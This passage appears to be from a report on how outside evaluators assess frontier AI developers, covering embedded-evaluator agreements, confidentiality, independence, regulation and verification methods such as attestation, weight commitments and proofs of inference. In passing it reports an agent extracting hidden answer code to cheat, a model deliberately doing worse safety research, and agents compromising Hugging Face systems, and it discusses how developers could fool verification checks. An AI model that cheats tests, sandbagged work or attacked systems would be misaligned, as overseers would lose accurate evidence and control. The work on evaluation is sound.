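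The agreement with Apollo is the easiest to compare with the earlier ones, because thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes its terms at length. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but it can't ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which the summer evaluators could not do.

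The rules on talking to staff are tighter. If an employee without OpenAI's pre-approval approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

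Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule has some merit, since an employee may be mistaken or imprecise, but it gives OpenAI control over the evidence least likely to exist in writing. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which discourages refusals, but readers still won't learn what the employee said.

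Staff may be reluctant to talk to evaluators anyway. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. All three criticised the November terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. Even if the firings were justified, they give other employees a reason to be careful.

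None of the four agreements covers how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research, so the company's figure of 46% for research tasks completed by agents still rests on its own analysis. METR recommends that outsiders assess how much AI speeds up a developer's research, as well as the developer's alignment and its control over its internal agents. OpenAI agreed to let METR look for misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, and provisionally agreed to another review of its monitoring. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests but cannot publish results about models that the company uses only internally.

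### The developer's case for secrecy

Developers worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival. Competitors would like to hire the people best able to assess a company's research, and a researcher who changes jobs still knows the previous company's training methods. The Indian Express reports that negotiators discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

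Both measures have drawbacks. The company cannot have an employee watch a private interview. A ban on working at two companies would require METR to use separate people for Anthropic and OpenAI, and experts are scarce. Anthropic has instead required a barrier within METR. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Like METR's rules for unreleased models, the barrier makes it harder for METR to check its own work. For example, colleagues who know another company's figures cannot point out that those figures support a different conclusion.

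Someone could also steal the information from the evaluator. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes background checks, restricted devices and training in which new staff practise answering awkward questions. It also gives advice on sensitive names in calendar entries and bets on prediction markets. METR had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an auditor checks whether security controls are suitably designed as of a given date, but not how well they work over time.

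METR published that description in February 2026. In March, attackers stole an API key, which lets a program use a model, and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither incident gave anyone sensitive information, but it calls both near-misses and now spends more on security. The stolen key worked only for public models. A key to an unreleased model would have let the thief use that model until somebody noticed, and perhaps collect enough outputs to train an imitation.

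*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on 39 experts and had Google's support, sorts such risks into seven categories. METR's incidents fit two of them, credential compromise and accidental exposure. Others include model theft, model manipulation, and access that continues after it should have ended. The paper rates the risks for six types of access, from sending a model questions to using the developer's computing infrastructure, and assigns the countermeasures to the developer, the evaluator or both. This makes it harder for a company to refuse all access by citing security in general, because it would have to name the risk and explain why no countermeasure is good enough.

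Hurel and colleagues also recommend familiar security principles, such as giving people only the information they need, for a limited time. These principles work well for a fixed test but badly for an investigation, because the evaluator may not know which records matter until it has seen them. METR and Redwood had this problem when they investigated an incident in which agents powered by OpenAI's models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

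Keeping the work on company devices deals with part of the security problem, since someone who breaks into METR's systems will not find files that never left OpenAI. But the evidence also stays with the developer, so evaluators who have a question after their access ends need the developer's permission to look again.

### Keeping the tasks from the developer

Evaluators also have reason to keep their tasks confidential, because a test measures much less if the model has trained on it. A company might cause this by accident, for example by training a new model on logs of its older models' work without noticing that some of the logs contain an evaluator's tasks.

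When METR tests a model through an API, it can keep the task files and scoring code on its own computers. But the model runs on the developer's servers, so the instructions and every file the agent opens have to go there. The scoring code normally doesn't, but if an agent cheats by reading it, what the agent reads goes to the developer too. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave an expected answer, it probably also sent that answer to OpenAI's servers.

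Outside evaluators find it harder to keep any part of a test from the developer when the test runs on the developer's machines. If an experiment needs 1,000 of the company's GPUs, the instructions, the data and any scoring done during the run are on computers that the company administers. An embedded evaluator who writes new tasks on a company laptop has the same problem.

A small leak of answers can noticeably change a model's estimated time horizon. METR's suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or longer. Suppose a model can solve 40% of them without having seen the answers, but has seen the answers to three. It solves those three and 40% of the other 28, which makes about 14 of 31, or 46%. If the tasks were all equally long and β were 0.86, as in the earlier examples, the model's estimated horizon would be about 30% too long.

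The evaluator can ask the developer not to store its tasks or train on them, but usually cannot check whether the developer complies. The evaluator can also write new tasks for each assessment, which is expensive when a task is meant to take a skilled person a week. Another option is to save the agent's finished work and score it later on the evaluator's own computers. That works for a program or a research proposal, but less well for an experiment whose result is a measurement taken on the developer's cluster.

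Evaluators can also look for signs of a leak by giving the model some tasks that have passed through the developer's servers and some new ones that people find equally hard. If it solves 70% of the old tasks and 45% of the new ones, the old tasks have probably leaked, though with few tasks in each group, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

Developers have a legitimate reason to watch these runs, because agents under test can attack real systems. METR said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of such attacks. A developer can monitor for attacks without letting its research staff read the tasks, but the evaluator then has to trust the company to keep the monitoring staff and research staff apart.

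### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' team. A company has good reason to check people who will see its secrets, but the power to approve them would also let it turn away a researcher who has criticised it.

METR's record shows how much an evaluator depends on being invited. Of the 15 model evaluation reports METR lists, 12 came from partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which METR was able to test without the companies' involvement because anyone can download them. To test a closed model before release, METR needs the developer's cooperation.

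An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explained that METR had tried only informal procedures with companies and did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments about access. The 2026 agreements are a large improvement. But a right to publish protects only the current report, and the company can still decline to invite the evaluator again. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

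The Hugging Face report is evidence for Chowdhury's view. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said that their wish not to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

Money probably has less influence on METR than access does. It accepts no payment for its assessments, and donors committed around $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Free tokens from a company for a thousand runs at $100 each would be worth $100,000, which METR could now afford to pay. But only the developer can supply tokens for an unreleased model.

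Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard. The operational part is harder for any embedded evaluator to meet, because it needs the company's systems to do its work.

Goodfire is further from the usual idea of an independent evaluator. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. A company that helps fix a model is badly placed to judge whether the model is safe, though Goodfire may still do valuable safety work.

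A company that has publicly promised independent assessment needs an evaluator people trust, and there are few of those, so developers have less power over terms than it might seem. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic says this does not describe all of its discussions. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over METR's findings. METR's reputation and the chief executives' promises in September probably helped bring this about.

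Freedom to publish a verdict may still not be enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because the science of loss-of-control risk is too young. Auditors have no settled methods to apply, and companies do not make standard claims that someone could confirm or refute. If Cotra is right, other researchers need to see the evidence and debate it, and an evaluator's right to criticise a redaction only partly makes up for the missing evidence.

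### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic defends embedded evaluation by comparing it to bank supervision, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour early.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with bank examiners counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He also argues that six people with an employee's access have to read an employee's volume of documents and will miss things. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive and hoped other developers would follow Anthropic.

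The Hugging Face investigation is an example of the volume problem that worries Krell. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More evaluators would help, if enough qualified people exist.

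Bank examiners differ from METR more in authority than in number. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings. But American bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential, so the public learns more from METR than it would from an examiner. Because METR's power comes from publishing, redactions damage its work more than they would a regulator's.

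### What the law can compel

In the United States, most federal testing still depends on the developer's agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Such work can be rigorous, as when CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time. But that test examined a product's security and did not measure how well OpenAI's internal models do AI research.

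Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also promised independent evaluation in September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump has called the one-page accord "morally binding". It does not specify how the evaluations should work, so each company can still negotiate its own terms.

The government can pressure AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Export controls can keep a model off the market, but they don't give an outside evaluator access to a company's training records.

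Illinois will go further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How independent the audits are will depend on who picks and pays the auditor. In ordinary financial audits, companies generally do both. The audits' value for judging AI research will depend on whether they cover models that a company uses only internally.

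The European Union has the strongest power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A developer that refuses an evaluation therefore risks much more than bad publicity. But some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers companies' internal testing, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, a developer could use a model to speed up its own research for months before the Commission had any right to examine it.

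A regulator with the legal power to demand access may still have to rely on the same small group of evaluators whom developers now invite, because that power does not increase the number of experts. METR already gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

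## Attested hardware and proofs of what was run

Even with good terms of access, or a legal right to them, an evaluator has to take the developer's word for much of what the computers did. In both the GPT-5 test and the speed-up study, METR relied on the developer to say which checkpoint had produced the scores. Researchers have proposed replacing such statements with technical evidence. A chip can sign a record of the software it loaded, a developer can attach a cryptographic proof to each model reply, or an evaluator can rerun a random sample of the logged runs.

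### How attestation works

Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that cloud computing increased interest in such hardware, because the operator has privileged access to whatever software a customer runs. In a developer-hosted test, the operator is often the developer itself. An attestation is a signed statement from the chip about the software in the protected area, and producing one takes five steps:

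1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes what others need to check its signatures.
2. The evaluator and the developer agree on the software for the test. They put it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number, and write down the result.
3. The protected area loads the software, and the hardware calculates the hash of what it loaded. This hash is called the measurement.
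4. The chip signs the measurement together with a random number that the evaluator has just sent, so that the developer cannot reuse an old statement.
5. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the measurement with the agreed value. If even one character of the software is different, the two will not match.

A developer can also make the match a condition for running the model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announced such a design in June 2025, calling it a sketch of early research. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a security chip measures every stage of start-up, and a key server releases the keys only if the measurement is right.

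A matching measurement shows that the agreed software was present, but someone still has to read it and confirm that it does what the test requires. The evaluator also has to trust the chip's maker. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on the vendor's keys and firmware and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. According to noze, Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its protection. That exclusion may not matter to a bank that rents a few servers, but it matters to an evaluator, who wants protection from the company that has the chips in its own building.

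The loss of speed is modest. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which protection reduced throughput by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one.

### Committing to a set of weights

A developer can publish a hash of a model's weights, which commits it to those weights without revealing them. Write the hash as

c = H(W)

where W is the weight file and H is a hash function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can work backwards from c to W. To swap models unnoticed, the developer would need two different files with the same hash, and finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, which is far beyond any computer.

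If the protected area includes the hash of the weights in its signed measurement, the evaluator can check that it is testing the committed model. If the servers that run the public product later attest to the same hash, the tested and released models are identical. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had only OpenAI's confirmation that they were. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because storing the weights in a more compact format changes the hash completely but may hardly affect the model's ability.

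A hash alone doesn't show which model the weights belong to. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that a customer needs to get the commitment from someone trustworthy other than the service under test. Similarly, an evaluator inside the company would need to connect the hash to a model that staff actually use.

A model's behaviour also depends on more than its weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes an example. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable, published on 9 June 2026, the system would silently degrade the model's behaviour if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. The possible methods included changing the prompt and adding steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Neither changes the stored weights, so a hash of the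 weights could be the same in a degraded session and a normal one. A test of AI research ability might well trigger such a classifier, so the measurement has to cover prompts, classifiers and serving code as well as weights.

### Looking inside a model without taking it away

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators will need access to a model's internal activity to counter test awareness that never appears in its chain of thought. Developers fear that such access would expose their trade secrets.

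*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes keeping the developer's weights in protected hardware while the evaluator works through a standard interface. The interface provides analytical signals but not the raw weights, and all output passes through a controlled exit that limits how much anyone could extract.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a similar architecture published by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. The architecture lets an evaluator record activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, and alter them to see how behaviour changes. The evaluator can also see which parts of the network handle each token and how sensitive an output is to each part of the input.

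A controlled exit can prevent an evaluator from taking most of a model's weights by capping how much data leaves. A model with 744 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 744 GB. Under a hypothetical cap of 1 GB for the whole evaluation, the evaluator could take out no more than about 0.13% of that data, whatever questions it asked. It could still learn the model's architecture, which takes very little space to describe.

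The formal part of the ICML paper consists of a threat model, which sets out the attacks the design must withstand, and an analysis of the remaining risks. The paper also describes three layouts that distribute trust differently between the parties. It rates the protected hardware as ready for production. The evaluation interface, however, is a design that "requires implementation and empirical validation", so there is no evidence yet that it would help an evaluator find a hidden ability.

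Pour Demain has tested part of its own system on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who write for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the platform, report that protection added 6.7% to the running time in normal use and 33.4% when a tool was copying out activations. Normally, the serving software records the GPU operations for one token and replays them with a single instruction. A replay cannot run the code that copies activations, so the processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions over an encrypted link. More detailed timings separate the causes:

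| Setup | Unprotected | Protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Replay switched off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Replay switched off, activations copied | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The percentages understate the slowdown for the evaluator. The protected run with copied activations took almost five times as long as normal unprotected serving, mostly because it lost the replay. Tinfoil thinks better software could avoid part of this slowdown by switching off the replay only for the layers under study.

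A simpler protected test already works on a commercial model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google pilot in which outside evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the responses either. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a light model well behind Google's best, but it was still an advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used the old GPT-2 model and public data.

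Google's pilot offers a way to keep tasks from the developer, at least when the tasks are lists of questions. Testing agents is harder, because both sides would have to agree on a monitor that runs inside the protected area and watches for attacks on real systems. Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the hardware to be secure even against the company operating it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure testing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place.

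### FlashProve and the cost of a proof

Cryptographic proofs of inference (running a trained model) do not require trust in a chip maker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using them to show that a model with secret weights had achieved its reported benchmark scores. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve. The developer commits to the weights and, for each request, produces a zkSNARK, a short proof that the committed weights turn the prompt into the reply. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, reply and proof can verify the result without learning the weights. An outside evaluator could use this to confirm that the model it tested is the one the public receives.

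The researchers tested FlashProve on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the computing times and proof size. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads takes about 17 seconds to check it. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model with vLLM, a standard program for that purpose, and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

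At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve needs about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove the same number from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

At that speed, proving an agent run of 10 million tokens would occupy one GPU for about 25 hours and cost $63 at the earlier price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. A thousand runs would cost $63,000. The proofs for each run would fill about 183 GB and take 46 hours to check. A larger model and longer contexts would cost more, but an AI company could afford even ten times as much. Other limits, most of which Infobae lists from the technical report, matter more:

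| Limit of the prototype | Consequence for a test of AI research ability |
|---|---|
| Handles at most 1,024 tokens of context | An agent that works for hours needs far more |
| Uses integer arithmetic and picks tokens deterministically | The proven model differs from the one that staff use |
| Hides the weights but not the architecture | Developers guard the architecture too, and Anthropic withholds it even from embedded evaluators |
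| May leak information about the weights through the time a proof takes | The developer would have to disguise the timing |

The difference in arithmetic matters because models normally run on floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds at every step, and small rounding differences can change which token scores highest. If the two versions had an independent 99% chance of agreeing on each token, they would agree on every token of a 300-token reply only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Ticong reports that when Anthropic's team compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer model, none matched its top choice at every position. FlashProve can allow some deviation, but allowing more weakens the guarantee.

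The prototype is also far from routine use. Ticong notes that Anthropic labels the code an unmaintained research artefact, and Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports no plans to deploy it. The team proved the protocol's security properties using the proof assistant Lean but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

Song, an independent researcher, tries to prove ordinary floating-point runs instead. *FlashProve-Next* also commits the developer to its hidden system prompt, a part of the configuration that evaluators usually cannot check. To save work, it proves only randomly chosen pieces of the calculation. If a share s of the work is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − s)^k. A dishonest developer could throw away failed proofs and try again, so Song allows for 2^64 attempts. When half of the work is wrong, 105 checks keep the chance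 that any attempt succeeds below

2^64 × 2^(−105) = 2^(−41)

Song needs 691 checks to catch a developer who falsifies only a tenth of the work. The default setting uses the lower number in each of three groups of checks, so it tolerates errors in just under half of the work. Even for a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, proving a reply took about 103 times as long as generating it. Song therefore has the developer commit to every reply and then prove a random 1%. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the full proof with random checks.

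### Rerunning a sample of the log

An evaluator can use the same idea without any advanced cryptography. If a developer has altered 5% of the runs in a long log, a randomly chosen run is genuine with probability 0.95. The chance that 60 randomly chosen runs include at least one altered run is

1 − 0.95^60 = 0.95

At $100 per run, the check costs $6,000, and it costs the same for a log of a thousand runs as for a log of a million. It works only under certain assumptions:

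- The log contains every run.
- The developer fixes the log before the evaluator draws the sample, for example by publishing its hash. Otherwise it could repair the chosen entries.
- The evaluator reruns them with the right weights and software, which may itself require attestation.
- A rerun can distinguish an altered entry from a genuine one.

The last assumption is hard to meet for agents. A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, GPUs can round differently depending on how they group their calculations, and a website the agent visited may have changed. The developer can save the random seeds and use GPU operations that always give the same result, but Song cites a slowdown of 58% to 98% for one library of such operations.

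An easier check is to feed the logged text back into the model and test whether the model would plausibly have produced each token. One such method, DiFR, can almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to four bits, according to Song. The checker needs the weights and the full text, so an evaluator would have to run the method in a protected area or on the developer's machines.

Random sampling is also bad at finding a few important changes. For example, a developer might alter ten of 1,000 runs, all on the tasks of eight hours or longer that largely determine a strong model's time horizon. A random sample of 60 runs from the whole log would include an altered one only 46% of the time. METR has 31 such tasks, which makes 186 long runs at six runs per task. If the evaluator draws all 60 from those, the chance rises to 98%. The evaluator should therefore sample most heavily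 where a change would affect the result most.

### When the evidence is about the wrong model or harness

Every technique in this section can confirm that a submitted model produced the reported results. But if the developer submitted its second-best model, evaluators could still draw the wrong conclusion about the company's research ability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate task. Besides verifying the developer's declared uses of computing power, someone has to verify that there are no large undeclared ones.

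Commitments can help a little. A developer could record the hash and date of every model it makes available to staff. An embedded evaluator could then check whether the list includes the model behind the company's everyday tools, and whether the tested model is the newest entry. The list could still omit a model that only a small team knows about.

A weak harness causes a similar error. The hardware can attest to the harness perfectly, and the signed record may make a misleadingly low score look more authoritative. Attestation doesn't improve elicitation during the test, but it can help afterwards if the developer keeps the committed weights, because a later evaluator can run them with better tools and know that any gain comes from the tools.

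None of these methods can detect a model that deliberately holds back. Song says *FlashProve-Next* does not address a model that strategically shortens its own reasoning. When GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research, the computers were still running its real weights correctly. Access to activations might reveal such behaviour, so the ICML design could eventually detect it, which a proof of inference cannot do.

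### Runs that nobody logged

Rerunning entries from a log cannot reveal runs the developer left out. A developer could run a test 20 times, log the five results it likes and pass any check of those five. With provable inference, it could likewise attach proofs only to the replies it wants to show.

Software in the protected area could number every run, so that a gap in the numbers would show that a run had been deleted. This works if the weights can run only there, but a developer normally has other copies of its weights and can try the test privately on other machines before the official count starts. An evaluator can prevent this by keeping the tasks secret until the test begins, as in Google's pilot, unless the developer designed the test.

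A verifier could also try to account for all the computing power. Baker and colleagues suggest intercepting data passing between chips, or measuring power use with sensors, and comparing the actual activity with the declared workload. The comparison would have to be extremely precise to find a missing test. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs provides 72 million GPU-hours in 30 days, so even if the accounts were accurate to 1%, 720,000 GPU-hours could go missing unnoticed. That is enough for two of the two-week, 1,000-GPU experiments described earlier, and for a very large number of ordinary agent runs.

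### Experiments on thousands of chips

A large training experiment is harder to verify than a conversation with a model. Each chip can attest to its own software, but the result also depends on the training data and on what the chips send each other. FlashProve covers single replies, not training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that a developer followed a declared training programme on a dataset it had committed to, but only for methods that adjust a small part of a model. OpenAI's reinforcement learning on gpt-oss was a much larger calculation than these.

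Rerunning parts of the experiment is more realistic. If the 1,000-GPU experiment saves a checkpoint every hour, its two weeks divide into 336 segments. An evaluator can repeat an hour of training from one checkpoint and check whether the result matches the next. Repeating 60 segments would use 60,000 GPU-hours and cost $150,000, or 18% of the cost of the whole experiment. If the developer had altered at least 5% of the segments, the evaluator would have at least a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

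The evaluator would need a large cluster that both sides trust, along with the exact data and software for each segment. Rounding differences can grow during training, so the evaluator would also have to decide how closely the results must match. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, detecting code and data designed to fool this kind of partial rerun. If the training program mistakenly rewards the wrong behaviour, a faithful rerun will do the same.

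Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that states determined to cheat could probably circumvent technical checks at this scale, whether built into chips or attached to them, until research made substantial progress. A company that wants a flattering test result has fewer resources for deception than a state and has employees who may object, so imperfect checks could still deter it. Baker and colleagues also recommend staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which need relatively little preparation and could reveal runs missing from the log.
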